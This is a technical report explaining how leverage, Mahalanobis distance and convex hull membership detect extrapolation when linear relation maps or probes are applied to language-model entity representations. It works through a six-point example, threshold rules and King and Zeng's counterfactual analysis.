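# Detecting extrapolation in representation space with leverage, Mahalanobis distance and convex hulls

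## What counts as extrapolation when a model applies a relation to a new entity?

Extrapolation means using a fitted model beyond the data it was fitted to. A straight line fitted to the heights of children aged two to ten predicts that a thirty-year-old will be about two and a half meters tall, and the formula gives no sign that this prediction is worse than the others. Applied statisticians therefore developed checks that compare a new point with the data before anyone relies on the prediction. Three of the best known are leverage, Mahalanobis distance and convex hull membership. This report is about how these checks work when the points are a neural network's internal vectors and the prediction is a fact about an entity, such as which country a city is in.

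### From a city to its country

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. When a name has several tokens, researchers usually use the vector at the last one. At a given layer, "Toulouse" is therefore a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

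An entity is anything that a fact can be about: a person, a city, a company, a molecule. A relation, such as "lies in the country", links each entity to an answer, and a relation map is a function that takes the entity's representation to that answer. The simplest useful kind is linear plus a constant:

y = Wx + b

Here x is the representation of the city, W a matrix of weights, b a constant vector, and y a vector that stands for the country. The network's final step uses y to score every word in the vocabulary, and the word with the highest score is the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such maps for 47 relations, including "city in country", in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They took W and b from the network itself, by averaging over eight examples how its output responds to small changes in x. A more common method is regression,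 which uses cities whose countries are known to find the W and b that give the smallest error. Researchers call a map fitted this way a probe.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that something this simple works for many relations in five language models, though it is not obvious that it should. It presumably helps that cities in the same country have more similar representations than cities in different countries (*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, 2021).

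### Two bodies of data

Every answer from the map depends on both the entities used to fit W and b and the text used to train the network. There may be as few as eight fitting entities, while the Llama-2 models were trained on two trillion tokens of text. A city can be unlike any of the fitting entities and still occur thousands of times in the training text.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) show how much a probe's error can depend on which places it was fitted to. They fitted probes to predict latitude and longitude from the names of 39,585 well-known places around the world, each with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. Then they left one country at a time out of the fitting data and tested the probe on that country. They measured proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's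 true location than that place's own prediction. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, Llama-2-70b, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, even though the network and its representations of the places were unchanged.

Gurnee and Tegmark also describe a mechanism that would produce such a drop. If the network represents membership of each country as a separate direction, a probe can predict latitude by giving each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, even if the network contains no map of the world. The fitting data would not determine the weight for a country that was left out. Gurnee and Tegmark regard their results as weak evidence against this account, because the probes put the omitted places in roughly the right direction relative to other places, though not at the right coordinates.

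Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the exercise on the same places with whole continents left out, using two language models and several kinds of fixed word vectors. Under random splits, R² was between 0.48 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With a continent left out, R² was negative for every representation, so guessing the average location of the held-out places would have done better. These results look much worse than Gurnee and Tegmark's, partly because the measures differ and probably also because omitting a whole continent leaves no nearby places in the fitting data, whereas Spain is still there when only Portugal is omitted.

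The opposite mismatch occurs in Gurnee and Tegmark's New York City data, where the fitting set covers the city but the network's training text apparently does not. The data consist of schools, churches, bus facilities and similar places, and under a random split the test places come from the same streets as the fitting places. Even so, R² for Llama-2-70b was 0.359, against 0.911 for the world data. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor result because most of these places are obscure.

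A diagnostic for extrapolation compares a new entity's representation with a single reference set, which normally consists of the representations of the examples used to estimate W and b. Nairobi will look remote if that set holds eight French cities and ordinary if it holds ten thousand cities from every continent, although its vector is the same in both cases. Calling an entity "far" is therefore meaningful only when the reference set is specified.

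The network's own training data can rarely serve as the reference set for a large model, though it might be preferable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that developers often disclose their pretraining data only in part or not at all. They add that training has several stages, each with its own data, so a coding instruction in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining text but unusual relative to the later instruction examples. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then introducing typos into the test text. Someone who receives a finished commercial model can't choose its training data in this way.

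### Inside and outside the data

The reference set is a sample from a distribution that could have produced other examples of the same kind. The data support is the region of representation space where examples from that distribution fall. Interpolation is prediction inside the support, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses essentially the same definition.

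This definition depends on the support, which nobody observes directly. With a single predictor, people usually use the range from the smallest observed value to the largest instead. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) gives this as the simplest usage and acknowledges that a precise general definition is hard to find. With many predictors, there are several possible criteria. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a point as extrapolation when it lies outside the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the examples. A looser criterion is how different the point is from the examples. The two criteria can classify the same point differently. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, note that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull but close to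 known examples than on a point inside the hull but far from any examples.

Examples often lie on a line or some other thin slice of the space around them, and a new point may leave the slice instead of going further along it. Ord (2024) calls this hyperpolation in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. It is a serious possibility for relation maps, where the space has several thousand dimensions and there are perhaps a few hundred reference entities. Here, extrapolation means any departure from the data support, including hyperpolation, and each diagnostic is a particular guess about where the support ends.

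### Far, changed or wrong

Suppose that a diagnostic flags a city. It is tempting to conclude that the country the map returns for it is wrong, but that runs together three questions:

- Is the entity far from the reference set?
- Does the relation that the map learned still hold there?
- Is the answer wrong?

A relation can still hold, and give a good answer, for an entity far from the training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark left whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on the missing type. For Llama-2-70b, the error on the world data rose modestly, from 0.113 to 0.147. They did not measure how far the missing types lay from the rest, but they found that the directions of greatest variation in the representations group places by type, so an omitted type probably occupied its own region.

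A relation can change while an entity's vector stays the same. Juba was a city in Sudan until July 2011, when South Sudan became independent. Suppose a network was trained on text from 2010, and a map was fitted that same year with Juba among the reference cities. After independence, Juba's vector is still at distance zero from the reference set, but the answer "Sudan" is out of date. A check that uses only x cannot detect the change. More training data does not remove the problem either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that broad pretraining increases coverage, but that the rule of the task can still change afterwards.

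Answers can also be wrong when the entity is ordinary and the relation has not changed. Hernandez and colleagues tried to find a linear map from companies to their chief executives. The test companies came from the same list as the fitting examples, and the language model, GPT-J, correctly named the executives of 69 companies when prompted. But none of the linear methods they tried reproduced more than 6% of GPT-J's answers. The map's linear form was at fault, since GPT-J apparently retrieves these names nonlinearly. Conversely, an inaccurate map can still give the right answer, because the output Wx + b may be far from its ideal position and still give "France" the highest score.

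An input's distance from the training data doesn't always predict whether a model will get it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the two disagree for image classifiers. It simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it, and counted how many of the classifier's errors the detector caught. Even when the outside images showed classes that the classifier had not been trained on, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because classifiers also make mistakes on images from inside the training distribution. The detector would also reject images that the classifier labels correctly. One classifier was right on 80% of artificially brightened photographs, compared with 94% of the originals.

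### Out-of-distribution inputs and how to score a detector

Machine learning researchers more often discuss out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than extrapolation. OOD inputs come from a different distribution than the training or reference data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the input looks different but the correct label stays the same, as when someone types a familiar city's name in capitals. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data. For the relation map, the equivalent is a city in a country that contains none of the reference cities.

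Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near and far by how much they resemble the ordinary ones, often without measuring a distance. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual near-OOD sets contain kinds of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10. For the much larger ImageNet, the division follows how hard the sets are to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). A finding that detectors do better on far-OOD data for ImageNet is therefore partly true by definition.

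An OOD detector gives each input a score, higher for more unusual inputs, and flags those that score above a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a common convention of setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. Even at that rate, most flags can be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Among 1,000 ordinary cities and 10 unfamiliar ones, a detector that catches all 10 will also flag 50 ordinary cities, so five in six flags will be false.

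Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs flagged against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

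Suppose four ordinary cities have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD cities have scores of 3, 4 and 7. The AUROC is the fraction of the twelve pairs of one OOD and one ordinary city in which the OOD city scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The OOD city with score 3 scores higher than two ordinary cities and ties with one, which gives 2.5. The city with score 4 scores higher than three, and the city with score 7 scores higher than all four. The total is 9.5 out of 12, an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the 7 with 700 would not change it.

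A correctly computed score can still have a low AUROC. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance score on the network's representations reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The dogs were out of distribution by construction, but training had not required the classifier to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped in its representation space.

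A high AUROC for OOD detection is only weak evidence that a score detects errors. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the best possible score for OOD detection is the input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ordinary one. Neither density depends on the model's prediction or the correct answer. Suppose the relation map gives the wrong country for two of the seven cities above, the ordinary city with score 3 and the OOD city with score 4. If we pair wrong answers with right ones, instead of OOD cities with ordinary ones, we get 5.5 wins out of 10. The same scores therefore have an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting OOD cities but 0.55 for detecting mistakes.

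## How do leverage and Mahalanobis distance measure extrapolation?

In a relation map fitted by linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the known answers in the reference set, and leverage measures how large those weights are. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the middle of a cloud of points, without any regression. But if the regression has a constant term, the two are the same measurement on different scales.

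In a small example, six reference entities have representations with only two features: (−3, −3), (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). They form a narrow band along the diagonal. Four new entities need predictions. P, at (2, −2), is well off to one side of the band; Q, at (4, 4), is beyond its end; R, at (2.6, 2), is at its edge; and S, at (0, 0), is in the middle.

### From least squares to leverage

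Put the reference set in a matrix X, with one row for each of the n examples and one column for each of the p coefficients. The first column consists of ones, and its coefficient is the constant term. The row for (3, 3) is therefore (1, 3, 3), and in the example n is 6 and p is 3. Let y hold the known answers, for now a single number per entity. Least squares picks the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives X'Xβ = X'y, where the prime marks a transpose, so the coefficients and the fitted values are

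β = (X'X)⁻¹X'y

ŷ = Xβ = X(X'X)⁻¹X'y = Hy

The matrix H = X(X'X)⁻¹X' is called the hat matrix because multiplying y by H gives the fitted values, written ŷ ("y-hat"). Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to John Tukey. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of example j's answer in the fitted value for example i. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, the weight of an example's own answer, is that example's leverage. The formula for H doesn't contain y, so leverage depends only on where the examples are.

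A new entity with row x₀ gets the prediction x₀'β. This too is a weighted sum of the reference answers, with weights c = X(X'X)⁻¹x₀. If each answer contains independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is

c'c = x₀'(X'X)⁻¹X'X(X'X)⁻¹x₀ = x₀'(X'X)⁻¹x₀

The right-hand side is the leverage of the new point, h(x₀). It equals the variance of the prediction divided by the variance of the noise.

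For the six reference entities, the formula works out as

h = 1/6 + (7x₁² − 13x₁x₂ + 7x₂²)/27

At S, each of the six answers has weight 1/6, so the prediction is their average and the leverage is 0.17. At P, the two entities at the ends of the band still have weight 1/6, but those at (2, 1) and (−1, −2) have weight 7/6, and those at (1, 2) and (−2, −1) have weight −5/6. The leverage at P is the sum of the squares of these weights, 4.17. The only evidence about how answers change across the band is the difference between the answers for entities on its two sides. Because those entities are close together, the prediction at P magnifies the noise in that difference, and its standard error is five times the one at S.

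A relation map returns a vector. Least squares fits each coordinate separately using the same X, so an entity has the same leverage h for every coordinate. The variance of each predicted coordinate is h times that coordinate's noise variance.

Interpreting leverage as variance assumes that the relation is linear, both at the new point and among the reference entities, and that the noise is equally large everywhere. If the true relation bends outside the band, this adds an error that h does not measure. The interpretation also assumes that the map was estimated by regression. Hernandez and colleagues did not estimate theirs that way, so leverage computed from their eight examples would only be a distance.

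The leverages of the reference examples always sum to p. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, and the trace of a product stays the same when the two factors change places, so

tr(H) = tr(X(X'X)⁻¹X') = tr((X'X)⁻¹X'X) = tr(I) = p

where I is the identity matrix with p rows. The average leverage is therefore p/n. In the example all six entities have a leverage of exactly 0.5, and six times 0.5 is 3.

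No reference example can have a leverage above 1. The fitted values already lie on the fitted surface, so multiplying them by H again doesn't change them. This means HH = H, so each diagonal entry hᵢᵢ equals its own square plus the squares of the other entries in its row, and it must therefore be between 0 and 1. If an example's leverage is 1, the fitted surface passes exactly through that example, whatever its answer is. New points don't have this limit, so P can have a leverage of 4.17.

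### The identity with Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point x from the reference set is

d² = (x − x̄)'C⁻¹(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean of the reference points and C is their sample covariance matrix, with n − 1 in the denominator. With a single feature, d is just the number of standard deviations from the mean.

To see the connection with leverage, subtract its mean from each feature. This changes the constant term of the regression but none of its predictions, so the leverages stay the same. Each feature column now sums to zero, which makes its product with the column of ones zero as well. X'X therefore splits into two blocks, the number n and the matrix (n − 1)C, and its inverse consists of 1/n and C⁻¹/(n − 1). The row for a point is now 1 followed by x − x̄, so

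h = 1/n + d²/(n − 1), or d² = (n − 1)(h − 1/n)

Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) give this proof for points in the data set in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, but it also works for new points. d² is 5 × (4.17 − 0.17) = 20 for P, 2.96 for Q, 1.43 for R and 0 for S.

For a given reference set, d² increases linearly with h, so the two rank all points identically. They also have the same AUROC on any test, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The identity requires the constant term. Without it, leverage measures distance from the zero vector instead of from the mean, and the rankings can differ. The identity also requires a single mean and covariance for the whole reference set, whereas many out-of-distribution detectors use a separate mean for each class.

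*Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) expresses leverage in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, ordered from most to least variation. A point has high leverage when it is far from the mean and much of that distance lies along directions in which the data vary little. In the example, the variance is 10.8 along the diagonal band and 0.4 across it. Q is 5.7 units from the center, twice as far as P, but its squared distance of 32 is divided by 10.8, which gives about 3. P's squared distance of 8 is divided by 0.4, which gives 20, so P has the higher leverage.

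Both measures scale distance by the data's own spread, so the units of the features don't matter. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses leverage to adjust the width of prediction intervals, recommends always centering and rescaling the features first. In ordinary regression with a constant term, this doesn't change leverage, because it multiplies X by an invertible matrix that cancels in x₀'(X'X)⁻¹x₀. It matters only when X'X is modified, as in ridge regression, where the added penalty affects large-valued and small-valued features differently.

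### Hidden extrapolation

P's two features are 2 and −2, both well inside the observed range of −3 to 3, so checking each feature separately would not flag P. It would flag Q, which is outside both ranges, although Q's prediction has less than a fifth of the variance of P's. Statisticians use the term hidden extrapolation for cases like P, where the individual values are ordinary but their combination is unusual.

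The textbook chapter *Outliers and Influential Observations* gives an example from a regression that predicts women's body fat from triceps skinfold thickness and midarm circumference. A new woman with a skinfold thickness of 19.5 and a midarm circumference of 29 would have a leverage of 0.175, higher than that of about 89% of the women in the data. A woman with values of 14 and 30 would have a leverage of 0.504, higher than that of any woman in the data. The data included skinfolds as thin as about 14, but apparently none with a midarm circumference near 30.

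Hoaglin and Welsch predicted the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4, which had low specific gravity and low moisture, had the highest leverage, 0.604. Other beams had lower specific gravity, and some were just as dry, but the other beams with low specific gravity were moist. Beam 4's strength was unremarkable given the fitted model, while the beam that clearly deviated from it, beam 1, had a leverage of only 0.418. Hoaglin and Welsch therefore recommend examining leverages and residuals separately, because neither is sufficient alone. Beam 4 still had a large effect on the fit, since removing it lowers the coefficient for specific gravity from 8.5 to 6.8.

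Searching for the input with the best prediction reliably produces hidden extrapolation. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, describe a tool in the statistics program JMP that searches for the settings with the highest predicted response. By default, it limits each predictor only to its observed range. They fitted a linear regression to predict diabetes progression from ten patient measurements. The fit was ordinary, with an R² of 0.54 on the training data and 0.44 on held-out patients. But the search ended at a combination of high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because the total includes the LDL. The leverage there was 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data, so the prediction had nearly fifty times the variance of the least certain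 fitted value.

When a model is linear in its predictors, its highest value within a box is always at a corner, and if the predictors are correlated, most corners contain no data.

### Where to put the limit

A leverage of 8.62 against 0.18 needs no threshold, but most cases are less clear. Several rules are in use, some for h and some for d². The identity puts them all on one scale. This table applies them to the six-point example:

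| Rule | Limit for h | Limit for d² | New points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training leverage | 0.50 | 1.67 | P, Q |
| 2p/n | 1.00 | 4.17 | P |
| Chi-square, 5% | 1.36 | 5.99 | P |
| 3p/n | 1.50 | 6.67 | P |
| F (Hotelling's T²), 5% | 4.22 | 20.25 | none |

Expressed as leverage, the most lenient limit is more than eight times the strictest. None of the rules flags R or S.

The simplest rules use a multiple of the average leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest, based on experience, paying attention to examples above 2p/n. The statistics program Minitab marks training examples above 3p/n or 0.99, whichever is smaller, according to its *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model*. The cap is useful for small data sets like this one, where 3p/n is 1.5, which no training example's leverage can exceed. Researchers also apply these rules to new points. *Determinants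 of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning*, a study of the proteins that stick to nanoparticles, uses three times the number of features plus one, divided by n. It also excludes test samples with large residuals, which is possible only when the answer is already known.

The effect of a cutoff at a fixed multiple of p/n depends heavily on the number of features. If the features are normally distributed and the reference examples far outnumber them, the 2p/n rule flags about 8% of ordinary points with two features, 2% with ten, and roughly one in a hundred million with a hundred. This happens because the squared distance of an ordinary point averages k, the number of features, but its standard deviation is only √(2k). With a hundred features, twice the average is seven standard deviations above it, so a point could be far more unusual than any ordinary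 one and still not be flagged.

The chi-square limit adjusts for the number of features. If the features are normally distributed with a known mean and covariance, d² follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and 5% of ordinary points exceed its upper 5% point. For two features that point is 5.99. Nobody knows the true mean and covariance, however, and estimates from six examples are poor. The F limit accounts for this. Ash and colleagues give the distribution of d² for a new point, under the name Hotelling's T², as

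T² ~ [(n + 1)(n − 1)k / (n(n − k))] × F(k, n − k)

With n = 6 and k = 2, the factor in brackets is 2.92 and the upper 5% point of F(2, 4) is 6.94, so the limit is 20.25. P's squared Mahalanobis distance is just below this limit.

An ordinary point would be as far out as P about once in 22,000 times according to the chi-square distribution, but about once in 20 times according to the F distribution. If the features are normal, the F figure is the right one, because six points give only a rough estimate of the spread across the band. The difference between the two limits disappears as data accumulate. With a thousand reference entities and two features, the F limit is 6.02, close to the chi-square limit.

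P's prediction may be unreliable even though P passes the F test. The test checks whether P could have come from the same distribution as the six reference entities, and with so few of them, almost any point would pass. The variance of P's prediction is 4.17 times the noise variance regardless of the test result. Leverage is arguably more informative than the test for deciding whether to rely on a prediction.

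Training examples need a different limit from new points, because each one helped determine the mean and covariance used to measure its distance. Their d² can't exceed (n − 1)²/n, which is 4.17 in the example, so the chi-square limit of 5.99 could never flag one. If the features are normal, a training example's d² follows a rescaled Beta distribution. The same distinction applies to control charts in manufacturing. JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* describes a Beta limit for charts of the data used to compute the estimates, and treats charts that use historical estimates separately. Hoaglin and Welsch give an equivalent F test for a single training leverage. Under that test, a leverage at least as high as beam 4's has a probability of about 5.6%, so the beam is flagged at the 10% level they recommend but not at the 5% level.

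Wang, Lyu and Banerjee (2025), in *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast*, use the Beta limit on language-model embeddings to detect sarcasm, metaphor and sexism. They add the new text to the reference sample, recompute the mean and covariance, and test the text as a member of that sample. This is valid, and for P it gives the same 5.1% as the F distribution. The normality assumption is more doubtful. In their normality tests, the sarcastic, metaphorical and sexist texts were closer to a normal distribution than the other texts, but most of the test statistics were still large. They set the final threshold on development data, which is sensible because the theoretical percentages may be wrong.

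The remaining rule compares a new point's leverage with the largest leverage in the training data. *Leverage*, a set of lecture notes, presents this rule as the way to identify hidden extrapolation, and JMP offers it alongside the multiple of p/n, according to its *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and in the example it is the only one that flags Q. But it can be much too strict when there are few examples. If we leave out any one of the six reference entities and treat it as new, its leverage relative to the other five is h/(1 − h), or 1.0. The largest leverage among those five is 0.72, so the rule would flag each of the six when it is left out.

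It is also sensitive to a single unusual example. If P joins the reference set, its leverage becomes 0.81, which is the new limit, and Q, with 0.75, is no longer flagged even though nothing was added near it. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* avoids most of this problem by using the 99th percentile of the leverages in a calibration set of examples kept out of the fit. About 1% of ordinary points will exceed that limit, whatever their distribution. This rule seems the most defensible for a relation map, if there are enough known entities to set a few hundred aside.

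### Leverage and the convex hull

The largest-leverage rule does have a geometric guarantee: a point that exceeds the limit is outside the convex hull of the reference set. Every point x in the hull is a weighted average of reference points xᵢ, with weights wᵢ that are not negative and sum to 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ wᵢh(xᵢ) − h(x) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x)'(X'X)⁻¹(xᵢ − x)

The right-hand side can't be negative, since each term is a squared distance times a non-negative weight. The leverage of x is therefore at most the weighted average of the reference leverages, which is at most the largest of them. A point with higher leverage than every reference point can't be a weighted average of them, so P and Q are both outside the hull.

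A point outside the hull can still have leverage below the limit, and R is an example. The quantity 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 3 for each of the six reference entities, so it is at most 3 for every weighted average of them. At R it is 3.2, so R is outside the hull, but its leverage is 0.45, below the limit of 0.5.

This mistake appears in the ecology literature. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, and later Bartley and colleagues define the statistician R. Dennis Cook's "independent variable hull" as the convex hull of the data points. Both state that a new point is inside this hull whenever its leverage is no higher than the largest in the data. But the leverage condition describes an ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid) that contains the hull. In the example, all six reference entities lie on the ellipse,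 and their hull fills 83% of it. R is in the remaining 17%, so it meets the leverage condition but is outside the hull. Finding out whether a point is in the hull requires testing that directly.

The error does little harm to the method Conn and colleagues built on it. They extended the rule to models without a simple hat matrix, such as those for animal counts, by replacing leverage with the variance of the model's prediction. A prediction at a location counts as extrapolation if its variance is higher than at every surveyed location. This definition is reasonable whether or not it corresponds to a hull.

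Whether a point counts as extrapolation depends on the form of the model. With one predictor and a straight line, only points beyond the ends of the data can exceed the largest leverage in the data. If the model also includes the square of the predictor, points in a gap in the middle can exceed it too. The data, plotted as (x, x²), then lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola is a weighted average of other points on it. A new point in the gap is therefore within the range of x but outside the convex hull of the data.

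The wooden beams show the same effect. Beam 6 is the only one with a moisture content between 8.9 and 10.5, and in the original regression it has the lowest leverage of the ten, 0.15. When *Leverage* adds squared moisture to the model, beam 6's leverage rises to 0.62, even though the beam is the same, because it is almost the only evidence of how the curve bends between the dry beams and the moist ones. For a linear relation map, the regression's columns are the coordinates of the representation, so leverage and the hull refer to representation space. They would refer to some other space if the map were nonlinear.

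### Estimating the covariance from limited data

The measures so far require the inverse of X'X or C, which doesn't exist when there are more features than examples. Ash and colleagues designed a distance called regularized T² to work in that case, and with any kind of predictive model. It replaces C with a weighted average of C and a matrix that keeps the features' variances but sets every covariance to zero. The weight comes from a formula. When data are scarce, the covariances count for less, so the method is less likely to flag a point just for breaking a correlation that may have arisen by chance. It flags a point when its distance exceeds the mean of the training distances by more than three standard deviations.

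They tested this on simulated normal data whose features were generated by a smaller number of underlying factors. In each data set, they took the two most correlated features and moved a test point in steps from the center of the data toward a corner of the observed ranges, the same kind of departure as P's. Because they knew the true covariance, they could calculate each step's true distance, and they counted a step as extrapolation if an ordinary point had less than a 5% chance of being farther away.

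False alarms stayed below 5% in every scenario with only continuous features. Detection depended on how far out the point was and how much data there was. With 20 features generated by 10 factors, the method missed most mild extrapolation in small samples but improved as the samples grew. With 100 features and 25 factors, it had a low detection rate when the features greatly outnumbered the examples. For a fixed number of features, detection was easier with fewer underlying factors. Ash and colleagues think the method should be conservative in small samples. If a relation map is fitted to a few dozen entities, an unflagged entity may therefore well be outside the pattern.

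These conditions were favorable because the data were normal and extrapolation was defined by Mahalanobis distance. The simulations show how well an estimated distance recovers the true one, but they did not measure prediction errors.

Ash and colleagues also applied the method to data from 6,253 production runs of steel drive shafts. They trained a small neural network on about three quarters of the runs and searched for the process settings least likely to produce pitted parts. The unrestricted search again chose settings that broke the correlations in the data. With regularized T² as a constraint, the search found settings that fitted the pattern of past production, and their predicted outcome was nearly as good.

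## What does a convex hull check show in high dimensions?

With several hundred features, almost every new point is outside the convex hull of the reference set, even if it comes from the same distribution. With only two or three features, the hull is often a more accurate check than leverage because it follows the outline of the data more closely than the ellipse of constant leverage does.

### Testing membership without building the hull

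In two dimensions the hull is a polygon that anyone can draw. With more features this soon becomes hopeless. As King and Zeng note in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the hull of n points with k features can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which for a thousand points and twenty features is 10³⁰. Their solution is to ignore the faces. Since the hull consists of all the weighted averages of the reference points, it is enough to look for suitable weights. The new point x is inside the hull of x₁, …, xₙ exactly when this problem has a solution:

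find w₁, …, wₙ ≥ 0 such that Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢxᵢ = x

The convex hull check is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It has n unknown weights and k + 1 equations, one for each feature and one for the sum of the weights. Linear programs usually minimize a quantity, but here any solution will do, so the software can stop as soon as it finds one. King and Zeng report that their program finishes in seconds even with very large numbers of variables.

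If there is no solution, there is a direction in which the new point lies beyond every reference point. In the six-point example, 2x₁ − x₂ gives such a direction for R, at (2.6, 2), so R is outside the hull despite its low leverage. S, at (0, 0), is inside because it is halfway between (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

But R is only 0.09 units outside the hull and 1.1 units from its nearest reference entity, while S is 2.2 units from its nearest one. S is in a gap in the middle of the band, and leverage doesn't reveal the gap either, since S has the lowest possible leverage, 1/6. Such low leverage is reasonable if the relation is linear, because all six entities then help to determine the prediction at S. But if the relation has a bump in the middle of the band, none of the six entities would show it.

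The convex hull of a network's representations may often contain large gaps. Gurnee and Tegmark found that places group by type along the main directions of variation in Llama-2's representations. If cities and landmarks form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them is inside the hull of the combined set, even if no known entity is near it.

A single outlier can also create a gap inside the hull. If the reference set included P, at (2, −2), the hull would extend to it, and (1, −1) would count as inside despite being well off the band. King and Zeng assume that researchers remove outliers before running the test.

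### Counterfactual questions

King and Zeng developed the test for political scientists who use regressions to answer "what if" questions, or counterfactuals. A model fitted to American data can predict how much a president's approval would drop if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and the same formula gives an answer for 200 points. Their concern is model dependence. A straight line and a slight curve may fit the data equally well but give very different answers far from those data, where there are no observations to show which is more accurate.

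They prove that the potential for disagreement grows with distance. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models that give about the same prediction at x*, a central point of the data or of a large cluster near the new point. Assume that the predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. The triangle inequality then gives

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)‖x − x*‖ + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

The last term is close to zero, so the limit on the disagreement is proportional to the distance from x*. This is only an upper limit, and two models may still agree far from the data. The proof also doesn't involve the hull. King and Zeng connect the two by observing that points outside the hull are generally farther from the data, but the argument supports a distance check more directly than a hull check.

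They offer a distance check as well. It uses a measure that the statistician J. C. Gower introduced, which for two points x and z is

G² = (1/k) Σ |xⱼ − zⱼ| / rⱼ

where rⱼ is the range of feature j in the data. A G² of 0.3 means that the two points differ by 30% of the range on average. King and Zeng recommend counting the share of examples within a certain G² of the new point. The radius they suggest is the geometric variability, a generalized variance equal to half the average G² between pairs of examples.

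In the six-point example the radius is about 0.2. Three of the six reference entities are that close to R, but none is that close to S, whose nearest neighbors have a G² of 0.25. The Gower check therefore accepts R and rejects S, while the hull check does the opposite. King and Zeng recommend using both, since the distance can reveal a void inside the hull. However, the Gower check treats each feature separately and so ignores correlations. P's nearest neighbors also have a G² of 0.25, so the check rates P no worse than S, although under the linear model P's prediction has 25 times the variance of S's.

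King and Zeng's main application used a large data set on the causes of state failure, in which each row describes one country in one year. They asked what would have happened had Canada been an autocracy in 1996, with its other characteristics unchanged. That point is outside the hull, because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. Poland as an autocracy in 1990, just after it became a democracy, is inside. They then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one row at a time. Of the 5,814 resulting points, 28% were inside the hull. The share was 53% for switched democracies and 18% for switched autocracies. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed produces points that don't follow the correlations in the data, which is how P came to be off the band.

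The political scientist Phil Schrodt objected that the variance of the prediction, which is leverage times the noise variance, already does what the Gower distance is supposed to do. King and Zeng replied in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that the variance formula assumes the regression model is correct, which is the assumption in doubt. They seem right. Leverage measures how noisy a prediction is if the relation map is linear, but the distance to the nearest examples is a better guide to how much the prediction depends on that linearity.

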